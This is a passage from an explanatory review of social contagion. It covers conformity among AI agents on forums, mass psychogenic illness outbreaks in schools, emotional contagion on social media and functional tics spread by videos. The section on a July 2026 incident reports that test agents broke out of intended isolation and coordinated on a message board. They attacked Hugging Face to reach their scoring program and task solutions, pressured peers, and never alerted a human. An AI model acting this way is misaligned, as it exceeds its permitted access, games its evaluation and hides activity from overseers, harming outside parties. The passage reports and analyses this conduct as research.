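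| No challenge after a reply that agreed | 44.7% | 83.6% |

Moltbook's much shorter threads leave less room for a challenge, but they don't explain the gap. When Hua and colleagues cut threads on both forums to the same number of replies, the agents still challenged less at every length.

They say that consensus "locks" in agent threads, based on the last row of the table. That wording implies that early agreement discourages later dissent, as a unanimous majority did in Asch's experiments. But a constant low rate of disagreement would produce nearly the same figure. The 61 Moltbook threads with usable replies averaged about 3.9 replies each, and 10% of all replies were challenges. If every reply had a 10% chance of being a challenge, regardless of earlier replies, about 74% of threads would contain no challenge in the 2.9 replies after one that agreed. The observed figure is 83.6%, but it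 comes from 55 threads, so the difference is within the margin of error.

The first replies also suggest that agents are disposed to agree. Only 4 of 61 first replies on Moltbook challenged the post, even though nobody else had commented yet and there was no group to conform to. Agents may agree with the author because their training favours agreeable answers, and each later agent may do the same independently. Alternatively, they may treat the author's opinion as evidence and defer to it, which would be influence but not group pressure. Showing the same post to many agents, with and without three agreeing replies, would distinguish a general habit of agreement from an effect of the earlier commenters.

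The comparison with people has several weaknesses. The PTT posts are in Mandarin and span twenty years, while the Moltbook posts cover seven weeks. Replies on PTT carry a tag for approval, disapproval or neither, which may invite disagreement. The subjects also differ, since almost all of the human gossip about peers came from one board about relationships. The researchers excluded nearly half of the agents' replies because they were spam, advertisements or deleted comments.

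Two human annotators also disagreed with many of the language model's decisions about which Moltbook replies to exclude. After correcting for such errors, Hua and colleagues found that challenges appeared in 1.5 to 3.6 times as many threads on PTT as on Moltbook. Per reply, challenges could be anywhere from equally common on both sites to 2.4 times as common on PTT. It is therefore fairly certain that challenges appear in more threads on PTT, but uncertain how many more.

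Many small threads can each end in agreement while opinions across the whole forum remain scattered. Li and colleagues found no stable set of influential agents, and when they asked on the forum who the influential agents were, the replies didn't converge on the same names.

### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark found a way to contact each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

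About 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined.

Few agents declined to take part. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and stayed out. Another avoided an especially damaging action but otherwise continued. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one dismissed the problem with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is the clearest statement of conformity in the record, though the agent also gave the impossible task as a reason.

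Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
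| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

Most of the agents apparently joined because they thought the attack could help with a problem they already had. Their stated reasons probably understate peer influence, since one of the models in the BenchForm study almost never acknowledged the group's effect on its answers. The labels are also uncertain because the investigators didn't check them in detail, and they warn that their analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

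Dissent worked in at least one case. An agent that was considering emailing a real person for access to data asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as a form of manipulation, and the first agent complied. Another time, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. In at least one case, an agent instead reported the problem on the message board, to the same group that was causing it.

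### Helping peers and serving the collective

Agents on the board regularly shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. Some also ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to give the others information. Other agents recruited them for this, usually choosing those that were close to running out of time.

The recruiters sometimes applied pressure. One agent promised to run such an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told it that its own task was already spoiled, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent weighed an impulse to keep its remaining time against "continuity and fairness" and appears to have gone ahead. Students who competed for a group prize in Deutsch and Gerard's study similarly mentioned an obligation to the others.

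Not every agent was willing to risk its task to benefit the group. The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared its own version, but removed it minutes before finishing because it decided that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

The agents also developed a vocabulary of "peers" and "the collective", which could reflect a group identity. Cassel and colleagues argue that the cause is unclear. The agents may have cared about one another as separate parties, or they may have treated the whole swarm as a larger self, in which case helping a peer would not be altruism. In their own experiments, the effect of shared identity varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more support to agents from their own model family than to others, while Grok 4.3 gave less to other copies of Grok.

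### Influence and shared training in the incident

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar instructions, and many had tasks that were impossible as specified. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed other agents' requests. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training.

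The agents on the board were also not a random sample of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, since most of them were already searching for a way to cheat when they found it. This is the homophily problem that Shalizi and Thomas describe, in which the same trait could lead an agent both to the board and into the attack. The joining rate above 90% in this group is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

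The agents nevertheless certainly influenced each other to some extent. They pursued a common plan with information they could only have got from each other, and hundreds switched to the attack soon after one agent confirmed another's discovery and posted the result. It is not known whether the number of participants mattered beyond the information they shared. A researcher could test this by showing the same model a message board with identical technical content and varying only how many agents appeared to have joined or refused.

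Transcripts can sometimes distinguish imitation from independent invention, as a small episode on the board shows. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea because the main board had become too crowded. The two agents were similar and faced the same problem, so they probably reached the same solution independently. The later agent's version caught on, and some hours afterwards an agent examined a peer's mailbox and decided, in its recorded reasoning, to adopt the convention. Without the transcripts, all three mailboxes would have looked like the spread of a single habit.

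## Mass psychogenic illness in schools and workplaces

When dozens of people in one building fall ill within an hour, doctors also have to tell influence from a shared cause, such as a gas, an infection or bad food. If investigators can't find a shared cause, they may diagnose mass psychogenic illness. *Characteristics of Adolescents Affected by Mass Psychogenic Illness Outbreaks in Schools* (Sapkota, Brunet and Kirmayer, 2020) defines it as the sudden onset and rapid spread of symptoms that suggest a physical illness but have no identifiable medical cause. *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues, 2000) uses a definition that adds that members of the group share a belief about what made them ill.

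The headaches and stomach pains of mass psychogenic illness are real, whatever caused them. Wessely (2000), in *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, explains that such symptoms come from identifiable processes in the body, even when anxiety triggers those processes.

Mass psychogenic illness has many names. "Mass hysteria" and "epidemic hysteria" are older terms that many doctors now avoid. "Mass sociogenic illness" emphasises that the illness spreads socially. "Mass conversion disorder" comes from the psychiatric term for symptoms such as paralysis or blindness that don't match any known neurological disease. Wessely dislikes "psychogenic" almost as much as "hysteria", because people take both to mean that the symptoms are all in the mind.

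*Predictors of mass psychogenic illness in a junior secondary school* (Siamisang, Phologolo and colleagues, 2022) describes two main forms of the illness. Mass anxiety hysteria causes headaches, dizziness, rapid breathing and fainting. It spreads quickly, often after a sudden stress, and usually ends soon after the group separates. Mass motor hysteria causes twitching, trouble walking or uncontrollable laughter. It spreads more slowly, lasts longer and tends to affect people who have been anxious for some time. The tic-like behaviours that doctors have linked to online videos resemble the motor form.

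### How investigators reach the diagnosis

Investigators test the air, water, food, blood and urine for anything that could explain the symptoms. They also look at who fell ill, where and when. A gas should spread through the ventilation system, and a poison should affect people who ate the same food. Psychogenic illness tends to spread among people who see or talk to one another. It often starts with one conspicuous case and a large emergency response, and most people recover quickly once they leave the scene.

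None of these signs is decisive, and Sapkota and colleagues note that researchers have found exceptions to every one. Jones and colleagues admit that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove that a toxic exposure hasn't escaped detection. Both explanations can also be true at once, because a few cases of real poisoning may frighten many people into feeling ill.

### McMinnville, Tennessee, 1998

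On 12 November 1998, a teacher at Warren County High School in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like petrol in her classroom. She soon had a headache, nausea, shortness of breath and dizziness, and several of her students developed similar symptoms. More students fell ill as they left the room. The school sounded its fire alarm, and hundreds of people stood outside while emergency crews arrived and ambulances took the teacher and several students away. That day 100 people went to the local emergency room, and the hospital kept 38 of them overnight.

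The fire department, the gas company and state safety inspectors found nothing wrong, so the school reopened on Monday. On Tuesday several students felt so ill that the school called ambulances and closed again. Another 71 people went to the emergency room.

Government agencies then began a much larger investigation. They surveyed the area from the air, explored nearby caves, drilled into the soil and collected more than 220 air samples. The national Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood and urine from about 100 people for solvents, pesticides, mercury and other poisons. None of the results explained the illness.

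The pattern of cases didn't fit a gas either. Jones and colleagues had information on 186 people with symptoms, who had fallen ill in at least 49 places in the school, including 36 classrooms on several ventilation systems. Six people fell ill outdoors, four at home and two while visiting students in hospital. Of the 186, 120 reported a smell, but they used more than 30 different words for it. Almost a quarter reported a fever, yet medical records showed only one temperature above 37.7°C.

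A month later, Jones and colleagues surveyed 284 students from the first teacher's classroom and 15 others chosen at random. A quarter had reported symptoms during the outbreak. The relative risk in the table is the share who fell ill among students with a characteristic, divided by the share among students without it.

| Characteristic | Ill among students with it | Ill among students without it | Relative risk |
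|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a smell | 49% | 14% | 3.5 |
| Knew that a classmate was ill | 46% | 13% | 3.4 |
| Saw another ill person | 40% | 16% | 2.4 |
| Female | 33% | 14% | 2.4 |

These associations fit contagion by sight and talk, but they don't establish it. Students who felt ill and went to the emergency room would have seen other ill people there, so they could have become ill before seeing them. A gas in one part of the building would also have made classmates ill together, but a student's location before the alarm made no difference to the risk, which counts against a gas.

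The one fault the investigators found was that several floor drains in the first teacher's classroom had dried out and could no longer keep gas from entering the room. This might explain what she smelled, but it can't easily explain illness in 36 classrooms or the second wave, which came after someone had refilled the drains.

Officials announced that the tests were normal and the school was safe, but did not call the illness psychogenic. The outbreak then subsided. The closures led to 18,000 lost person-days of school, and medical charges exceeded $93,000. More than a month later, local media were still reporting headaches that people blamed on the school, and rumours of a cover-up persisted. Three senior state health officials had independently suggested mass psychogenic illness before the full investigation began. Jones later told The Batavian, a New York State news site, that telling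 a public meeting about the psychogenic cause was one of the most stressful moments of his career.

### Poisoned biscuits in Bangladesh

Rumours can spread an illness to people who never saw the first cases. *Outbreak of Mass Sociogenic Illness in a School Feeding Program* (Haque, Kundu et al., 2013) describes an outbreak in northwest Bangladesh in October 2010. A girl noticed that the label on her free school biscuits was black instead of blue, because the factory had run out of blue ink. She told two classmates that the biscuits were poisonous and asked for a different packet, but her teacher insisted that she eat them. Within half an hour she had stomach pain and blurred vision, and she fainted. Another 38 pupils fell ill within about 20 minutes.

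The next day three pupils at a second school developed similar symptoms. An angry crowd came to their classroom and blamed the biscuit supplier, and another 30 pupils fell ill. The teachers said they hadn't handed out any biscuits that day. Two days later a girl at a third school told her classmates that pupils at the first school had died, a false rumor she had heard from her aunt by phone. Pupils there began to fall ill about two hours later, after eating their biscuits, and more fell ill when they saw their mothers crying.

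The second school provides better evidence of a psychogenic cause than any negative laboratory test, because 33 pupils there developed symptoms without eating the biscuits. But Haque and colleagues defined a case as a pupil with symptoms after eating the biscuits that day, so their 44 official cases exclude these 33 pupils.

The evidence from the first school is weaker. Teachers there told pupils to throw their leftover biscuits into a ditch, and the investigators arrived more than a week later, so they could collect only other packets from the same delivery. They found no rancid biscuits in storage and none of the three kinds of harmful bacteria they looked for in stool samples, but they couldn't test what the first girl ate.

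In 2013, pupils at a girls' school in Bangladesh fell ill in an outbreak they blamed on cake. For *Mass Psychogenic Illness* (2016), Tarafder, Khan and colleagues asked the 93 girls admitted to hospital how their illness began. According to their table, 63% felt ill while helping to move sick classmates, 20% after only seeing them, and 11% while watching television coverage at home. The categories overlap, and nobody counted the helpers who stayed well, so the figures don't show how likely helpers were to fall ill.

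### Who falls ill

Most people who witness an outbreak stay well. Researchers can study how those who fall ill differ by running a case-control study, which compares affected people (cases) with unaffected ones (controls). The results are usually odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no association.

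Siamisang and colleagues studied an outbreak at Lempu Junior Secondary School, a boarding school in Botswana, in March 2019. The first girl had trouble standing, and her legs moved as if she were dancing. Three more girls had similar symptoms two days later. Cases rose sharply after officials decided to send affected students to a hospital 130 km away, which admitted 133 of them within days.

Two months later the researchers interviewed 142 affected girls and 202 unaffected ones. They left boys out of the analysis because they had interviewed only one affected boy. The table shows which factors still predicted illness after adjusting for the others.

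| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding at the school | 13.2 | 4.7–37.0 |
| Evaluation by a psychologist or social worker | 2.6 | 1.5–4.5 |
| Contact with sick peers | 2.3 | 1.2–4.6 |
| Contact with a spiritual healer | 2.0 | 1.1–3.3 |
| A past traumatic event | 1.8 | 1.0–3.1 |

Of the girls interviewed, half of the boarders were cases (136 of 272), compared with 8% of the day students (6 of 72). The boarders were therefore about six times as likely to fall ill, not 13 times as the ratio of 13.2 might suggest. Boarders see more of each other, which would help symptoms to spread, but they also share food, water and living conditions. Among the boarders, those who thought their dormitory was poorly lit had 6.8 times the odds of being ill, and those who thought it was secure had 0.3 times the odds.

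Some of the other predictors may be results of the illness, since a girl who had lost control of her legs would be more likely to see a psychologist or a healer afterwards. Depression and anxiety scores didn't predict who fell ill, but so few girls had abnormal scores that the study couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect.

In Nepal, school outbreaks often take the form of *chhopne*, in which children fall to the ground writhing and shouting, and may seem to be possessed by a spirit. Sapkota and colleagues compared 193 affected students at 12 schools with 186 unaffected ones. Nearly all were girls. When the researchers tested each characteristic separately, the clearest predictor was how easily a student responded to hypnosis. Each point on a 12-point scale of this was associated with 21% higher odds of being a case, and each point on a scale of past physical abuse with 7% higher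 odds. A questionnaire about how readily students caught other people's emotions didn't predict who fell ill (odds ratio 1.02 per point, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.04).

No predictor remained significant when the researchers put all 15 into one model. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the model apparently covered only about a third of the students. The researchers report a chi-squared statistic (χ²) of 22.5 and a Cox–Snell *R*² of 0.173. Since

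*R*² = 1 − e^(−χ²/*n*)

the number of students, *n*, must have been about 118. Fifteen predictors are a lot for so small a group.

The choice of controls probably hid some differences too. Most controls were close friends whom the affected students had named. This ensured that they had seen similar episodes, but friends tend to resemble each other, so comparing them makes any trait they share look unimportant. The study also can't show whether girls are at greater risk, because girls mostly named other girls.

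A further analysis found that students who scored high both on hypnotic response and on detachment during a past trauma had a 73% chance of being a case. But 51% of the students in the study were cases by design, so the 73% figure doesn't predict how many such students would fall ill in an ordinary school.

### Le Roy and the cameras

In autumn 2011, teenage girls at the high school in Le Roy, a small town in western New York, began having tics, jerking limbs and involuntary sounds. By early 2012 nearly 20 people had symptoms, almost all of them girls. State health officials found no infection or toxin that could explain the illness. Neurologists who treated many of the patients diagnosed conversion disorder and concluded that it had spread through the group. Several of the girls appeared on national television with their symptoms. The environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich suggested that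 chemicals from a 1970 train derailment might be the cause.

The neurologists thought that the publicity was making the symptoms worse and reported that patients improved as the coverage faded. That fits the idea that watching and worrying keep an illness going. But nobody could compare these girls with similar patients who had no publicity, and some would probably have recovered anyway. News crews also tend to leave when an outbreak is ending, so recovery can cause the fall in coverage.

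Media coverage may also have played a part in other outbreaks. Jones and colleagues think intense coverage probably raised anxiety in McMinnville and may have contributed to the second wave. The case of the Bangladeshi girls who felt ill while watching television is more direct evidence, though they may already have eaten the cake and heard about their classmates.

### Experiments on watching someone fall ill

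Researchers can test the effect of seeing a sick person by randomly choosing who sees one. Lorber, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2007), in *Illness by suggestion*, randomly assigned students either to inhale or not to inhale an inert substance, which they described as a suspected environmental toxin linked to four symptoms. Half of the students also watched a woman who was working for the experimenters inhale it and then show those symptoms.

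Students who inhaled the substance reported a greater increase in symptoms than those who didn't, especially in the four symptoms they had been warned about. Their observed behaviour also changed, so the effect wasn't limited to self-reports. Watching the woman significantly increased the four symptoms among female students but not male students. Lorber and colleagues suggest this difference might explain why outbreaks affect more women.

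*The Effects of Observation and Gender on Psychogenic Symptoms* (Mazzoni, Foan and colleagues, 2010), a follow-up experiment, casts doubt on that explanation. Volunteers rated their symptoms every ten minutes for an hour. The ratings included four symptoms that nobody had mentioned, to allow for women's general tendency to report more symptoms. Watching someone show the expected symptoms increased those symptoms regardless of gender. The presence of a person of the volunteer's own sex also increased them, even if that person showed no symptoms. In the 2007 experiment the sick person was always a woman, so only the female students watched someone of their own sex.

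Klauß, Kunkel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by observing*, reviewed 21 studies of how seeing other people's reactions to a treatment changes one's own. Many concerned pain. For nocebo effects, meaning harm that comes from expecting harm, the average effect size (*d*) was a moderate 0.61, with a range from 0.04 to 1.5. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores are bell-shaped, a *d* of 0.61 means that the average person who watched reported more harm than about 73% of those who didn't. In one of the experiments most like an outbreak, which gave 96 volunteers a sham nasal spray, *d* was 0.56.

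Seeing someone suffer side effects may add little when people have already been warned of them. In an experiment, *Positive social modeling attenuates nocebo side effects* (2025), people who were only warned reported as many side effects as people who were warned and also saw someone suffer them. Seeing someone take the treatment without side effects made symptoms milder in both groups. Seeing one healthy person can apparently weaken an expectation of illness, much as one ally weakened the majority's influence on Asch's subjects.

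These experiments show that expectation and watching others can produce real symptoms in healthy people. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, or that it caused any particular outbreak.

### Objections to the diagnosis

One objection to the label is that it can hide a real exposure. In 1981 Faust and Brilliant, whom Tarafder and colleagues cite, asked in the title of a paper whether "mass hysteria" was an excuse for incomplete investigation of low-level contamination. Haque and colleagues mention that at least 25 children died in the Indian state of Bihar in July 2013 after eating contaminated school meals. Assuming that those children were only frightened would have been a terrible mistake.

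But testing more samples doesn't bring certainty either, because some results will be wrong. If each of 220 air samples had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²²⁰, or 89%. Jones and colleagues add that a vigorous search can itself convince a community that officials are hiding something. Positive evidence, such as illness in people who had no exposure, answers the objection better. The pupils who fell ill without eating any biscuits are an example. A diagnosis that rests only on negative tests remains open to doubt.

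Another objection is that doctors use the label to dismiss girls and women. In McMinnville, women and girls were 52% of the school but 69% of the people with symptoms. In Botswana and Nepal, they were more than 95% of the people with symptoms. Investigators also treat a female majority as a sign of the condition. This risks circular reasoning, because doctors may then diagnose it more readily in groups of girls, and those cases would seem to confirm the pattern.

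Circular reasoning can't account for the whole sex difference in McMinnville, because Jones and colleagues surveyed students of both sexes, whether or not they had been ill. Part of the difference may come from women's tendency to report more symptoms, and part from who spends time with whom. If people respond more strongly around their own sex, as Mazzoni and colleagues found, an illness that starts among girls who share a dormitory will mostly spread to other girls.

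Even a correct diagnosis can harm people if they hear it as an accusation. Wessely points out that patients whom others doubt can prove their distress only by continuing to have symptoms. Employers face this risk too. In 1787 a doctor, St Clare, ended an outbreak among Lancashire cotton-mill workers by declaring it "merely nervous, easily cured and not introduced by the cotton". But when 34 workers fell ill on New York's Triborough Bridge some two centuries later, the bridge authority was reluctant to endorse a psychogenic diagnosis because, its spokeswoman said, it didn't want to make light of what had happened to them.

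The diagnosis can also lead investigators to a cause other than poison. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* (Khatiwada, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) describes a school in eastern Nepal where 25 of 170 girls collapsed or cried uncontrollably over six weeks, mostly during or around mathematics lessons. The doctors examined the girls but ran no laboratory tests. Interviews revealed that students were physically punished for mistakes in mathematics, and that many believed a girl had died violently near the washroom. The school banned corporal punishment and added breaks, while the doctors counselled the girls and explained the illness to their families. Three new cases appeared the following week and none after that. Six girls were still having episodes three months later, but the doctors recorded none at six months or a year. Because the changes came at once, nobody can tell which helped.

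## Tics, moods and symptom reports that spread online

Moods and even physical symptoms seem to spread between some people connected only through posts and videos, unlike pupils who fall ill in one school and can see and hear each other. Research on moods covers millions of users and finds small effects. The tic studies are much smaller, with a few hundred patients in total, many of them severely disabled.

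### Moods on Facebook

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a one-week experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. Facebook showed some of them fewer positive posts from friends in their News Feed and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in the posts they wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words, and people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive ones. Because Facebook decided who saw what, homophily can't explain the difference.

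*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the changes as slight. In a sample this large, even tiny differences are statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each of two groups, a gap of about 0.009 standard deviations would meet the usual threshold. The result is therefore good evidence of an effect, but a weak guide to how much any one person's posts changed.

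Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment* quotes the experiment's method, which counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a standard list. "I'm not happy about this" would probably have counted. Kramer and colleagues measured the words people posted, but they claim that people came "to experience the same emotions without their awareness".

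Facebook hadn't told these users about the experiment. The researchers relied on its Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account. PNAS, which published the study, then issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that raised questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Live Science's *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study* quotes PNAS editor Inder Verma, who pointed out that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule, the US regulations on research with human subjects. Critics also objected that nobody outside the company had given the experiment a meaningful ethical review.

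### Rain in one city and posts in another

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, studied Facebook without altering anyone's feed. They used rain, which affects people's moods but which no mood can cause. Their data covered 1,180 days and the 100 largest cities in the United States, and the method has three steps:

1. Measure how rain changes posts in the city where it falls. On an average rainy day, the number of positive posts fell by 1.19% and the number of negative posts rose by 1.16%.
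2. Measure how posts change among those residents' friends in cities where it is dry that day.
3. Divide the friends' change by the residents' change, which gives the effect of one extra post.

Each extra positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts by friends, and each extra negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. These figures are totals over all of a person's friends, so for someone with 200 friends, 1.29 extra posts is less than one hundredth of a post per friend. Coviello and colleagues estimate that a rainy day in New York adds about 1,500 negative posts there and 700 by friends elsewhere. The ratio of 700 to 1,500 is lower than 1.29 because the 700 excludes friends who also live in New York.

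This design avoids the problem that Shalizi and Thomas describe, because similar people may become friends but their similarity doesn't affect the rainfall. Coviello and colleagues also tested whether future rain predicted friends' posts today, and it didn't. Their results held when they allowed for posts about the weather. Rain could still affect distant friends in other ways, for example by spoiling a planned visit.

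Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, used a weaker method, closer to the one used on Moltbook. For 3,800 Twitter users, they collected the tweets that each person could have seen in the hour before posting. They shuffled these tweets among all users to get a baseline. Before a person posted a negative tweet, 21.6% of these tweets were negative, compared with a baseline of 17.3%. Before a positive tweet, 38.9% were positive, compared with 34.4%.

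Ferrara and Yang warn that homophily or a shared cause, such as a lost football match, could affect these differences of four to five points. They also report an almost perfect linear relationship between the tone people saw and the tone they then wrote (*R*² = 0.975). But this relationship is between averages over groups of tweets, which hide most of the variation between individual tweets, so it doesn't mean that exposure largely determines what a person writes.

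None of the three studies measured feelings. Someone whose friends are complaining may leave out good news because it would seem tactless. Coviello and colleagues found that each extra negative post reduced friends' positive posts by 1.26, which could reflect either tact or sadness. Ferrara and Yang add that sympathy can look like contagion and that their software can't detect sarcasm. To learn whether a mood has spread, researchers would also have to ask people how they feel or observe them away from the site.

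### A surge of sudden tics

Tics are sudden, rapid movements or sounds, such as blinking or throat clearing. In Tourette syndrome, they usually begin in early childhood, build up slowly, and start in the face before moving down the body. Boys have the condition three to four times as often as girls. From 2019, and especially from 2020, specialist clinics began to see a different pattern in teenagers, most of them girls, who developed severe symptoms within hours or days. They flung their arms, hit themselves and shouted obscenities or odd phrases.

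Doctors call these symptoms functional tic-like behaviours. "Functional" means that they seem to come from how the brain is working, without any damage a doctor can identify. It doesn't mean that patients are pretending.

Psychiatric News' *'Outbreak' of Sudden Tics Among Teen Girls Has Surprising Global Similarity* (2022) reports that patients with sudden tics made up 1% to 2% of the caseload at eight Tourette clinics in five countries before the pandemic, and up to 35% by the time of the article. *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* (Casaletto, Morse and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 1% to 5% earlier and 20% to 35% in June 2021.

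A rising share can exaggerate the increase in cases. Suppose a clinic sees 98 patients with ordinary tics and two with functional tics, and the functional share then rises to 35%. If ordinary referrals stay the same, the clinic now has about 53 functional cases. If half of the ordinary patients stay away during a lockdown, it has only about 26.

Counts from a Boston clinic suggest that the increase was real. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) reports that the clinic's new functional cases rose from 2 to 17 after the pandemic began, while its new cases of ordinary tics went from 114 to 112. The surge has since eased. Casaletto and colleagues report that cases in one large cohort peaked in 2022, though clinics still see new ones.

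### The German outbreak

Germany's outbreak began before the pandemic. In February 2019 Jan Zimmermann, a young man who describes his symptoms as Tourette syndrome, launched the YouTube channel *Gewitter im Kopf* ("Thunderstorm in the brain"), which gained a million subscribers in under three months. *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) describes patients who came to a clinic in Hannover after watching the channel. The clinic had diagnosed 44 such patients by September 2021, and 32 took part in the study.

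The 32 patients had a median age of 17 when symptoms began, and half were female. The onset was abrupt in 27. Each patient had, on average, about 19 different complex vocal symptoms, ranging from single words to whole sentences. All but two had other psychiatric symptoms, and 15 also had Tourette syndrome. Earlier doctors had diagnosed 30 of the patients with tics or Tourette syndrome, and none had correctly diagnosed the functional symptoms.

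A second paper, *What distinguishes patients with mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2023), compared the same 32 patients with 1,032 people who had Tourette syndrome or another chronic tic disorder.

| Characteristic | Functional symptoms after the channel | Tourette syndrome or chronic tics |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at onset | 19.2 | 7.0 |
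| Female | 50% | 23% |
| Obscene or socially inappropriate symptoms | 97% | 28% |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 9% | 45% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 47% | 72% |
| Anxiety | 41% | 31% |
| Depression | 31% | 23% |
| Can suppress symptoms for a time | 84% | 85% |

The last three differences aren't significant. The paper's table lists the age at onset for chronic tics as 17.0, but Gary and colleagues give 7.0, which is probably correct because it fits the paper's test statistic. The two groups overlap, since nearly half of the 32 also had Tourette syndrome. Even specialists find the conditions hard to tell apart. Fremer and colleagues cite an unpublished poll at a 2022 conference in which only half of the Tourette experts felt confident they could do so.

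### Signs of copying

The patients' symptoms closely resembled those of the channel's host, who also threw food, insulted people and shouted words for food. Fremer and colleagues found an overlap in all 32 patients and concluded that the host was the outbreak's "virtual" index case, the first case from which the others spread.

That 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2023 study included only patients whose symptoms clearly overlapped with the host's. The clinic saw others in the same period with functional symptoms and no clear link to the channel. The names patients gave their condition are more telling. The host calls his "Gisela", and 17 of the 32 patients had also chosen an old-fashioned German name, such as Günter or Hildegard. Patients who had never heard of the channel would be very unlikely to do this. It shows that they knew the videos well and identified with them,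 though a person could also borrow the habit for symptoms that began for other reasons.

The sex of the patients is further evidence of this. In an international registry of 294 patients, 87% were female, and the best-known video makers with tics in English-speaking countries were women. In Hannover, where the host was a man, half the patients were male. The patients with Tourette syndrome don't explain this difference, since 7 of the 17 without it were also male. People may copy someone of their own sex more readily, as they did in an experiment by Mazzoni and colleagues on watching someone fall ill.

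Abrupt onset is weaker evidence of copying. Gary and colleagues describe 11 adults with functional tics seen at a London clinic between 2011 and 2013, before this wave of tic videos, and all had an abrupt onset. Functional tics differ from Tourette syndrome in starting suddenly, whatever triggers them.

Improvement after diagnosis also fits any functional illness. In Hannover, 4 of the 32 patients improved markedly as soon as they heard the diagnosis. In a study of 29 young patients in Virginia, 82% improved, half of them starting within about three weeks of diagnosis. A patient who learns that she doesn't have Tourette syndrome has less reason to expect more tics. But people tend to see a specialist when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would have improved soon afterwards anyway. A longer Hannover follow-up found no link between accepting the diagnosis and recovering.

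### Stress, earlier illness and better recognition

The pandemic is an obvious alternative cause. Martindale and Mink (2022) note in *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* that nearly 168 million children worldwide missed a full year of school, and that lockdowns also increased social media use. The pandemic can't have started the German outbreak, because 19 of the 32 Hannover patients fell ill before COVID-19 reached Germany. It could have made that outbreak larger and caused many of the cases elsewhere.

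Personal stress was common too. Gary and colleagues report that 79% of 53 Danish patients had a trigger such as bullying, exams or family conflict around the time their symptoms began, compared with 13.5% of 200 patients with Tourette syndrome. Patients whose illness starts on a particular day may search harder for a trigger, which would inflate the gap.

Many patients were also already unwell. In the international registry, 66% had an anxiety disorder and 28% a mood disorder. The patients' age and sex may partly explain this, since the difference in psychiatric illness between the two Danish groups was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for both.

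These causes can work together. Stress and anxiety could explain why so many teenagers developed functional symptoms at once, and the videos could explain why the symptoms took the form of tics and swearing. Fremer and colleagues note that other functional disorders also increased during the pandemic, which supports the role of stress and anxiety.

Doctors also became better at recognising the condition. Casaletto and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the increase, and the Hannover patients' earlier misdiagnoses show that doctors could have missed many cases. But better recognition would move patients from one diagnosis to another, so ordinary tic cases should have fallen as functional ones rose, and in Boston they hardly changed.

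### Exposure without a control group

Psychiatric News reported that all of the patients had developed symptoms after watching influencers with tics. Later figures are lower. Among the 294 patients in the registry, 57% had seen such content before their symptoms began, compared with 18% in a Sydney clinic.

Interpreting a figure like 57% requires knowing how many healthy teenagers had seen the same videos. Psychiatric News reported that TikTok videos tagged "tourettes" had 5.2 billion views by May 2022. If 20% of healthy teenagers had watched some, the patients' odds of exposure would be about five times as high as theirs, but if 57% had, there would be no association.

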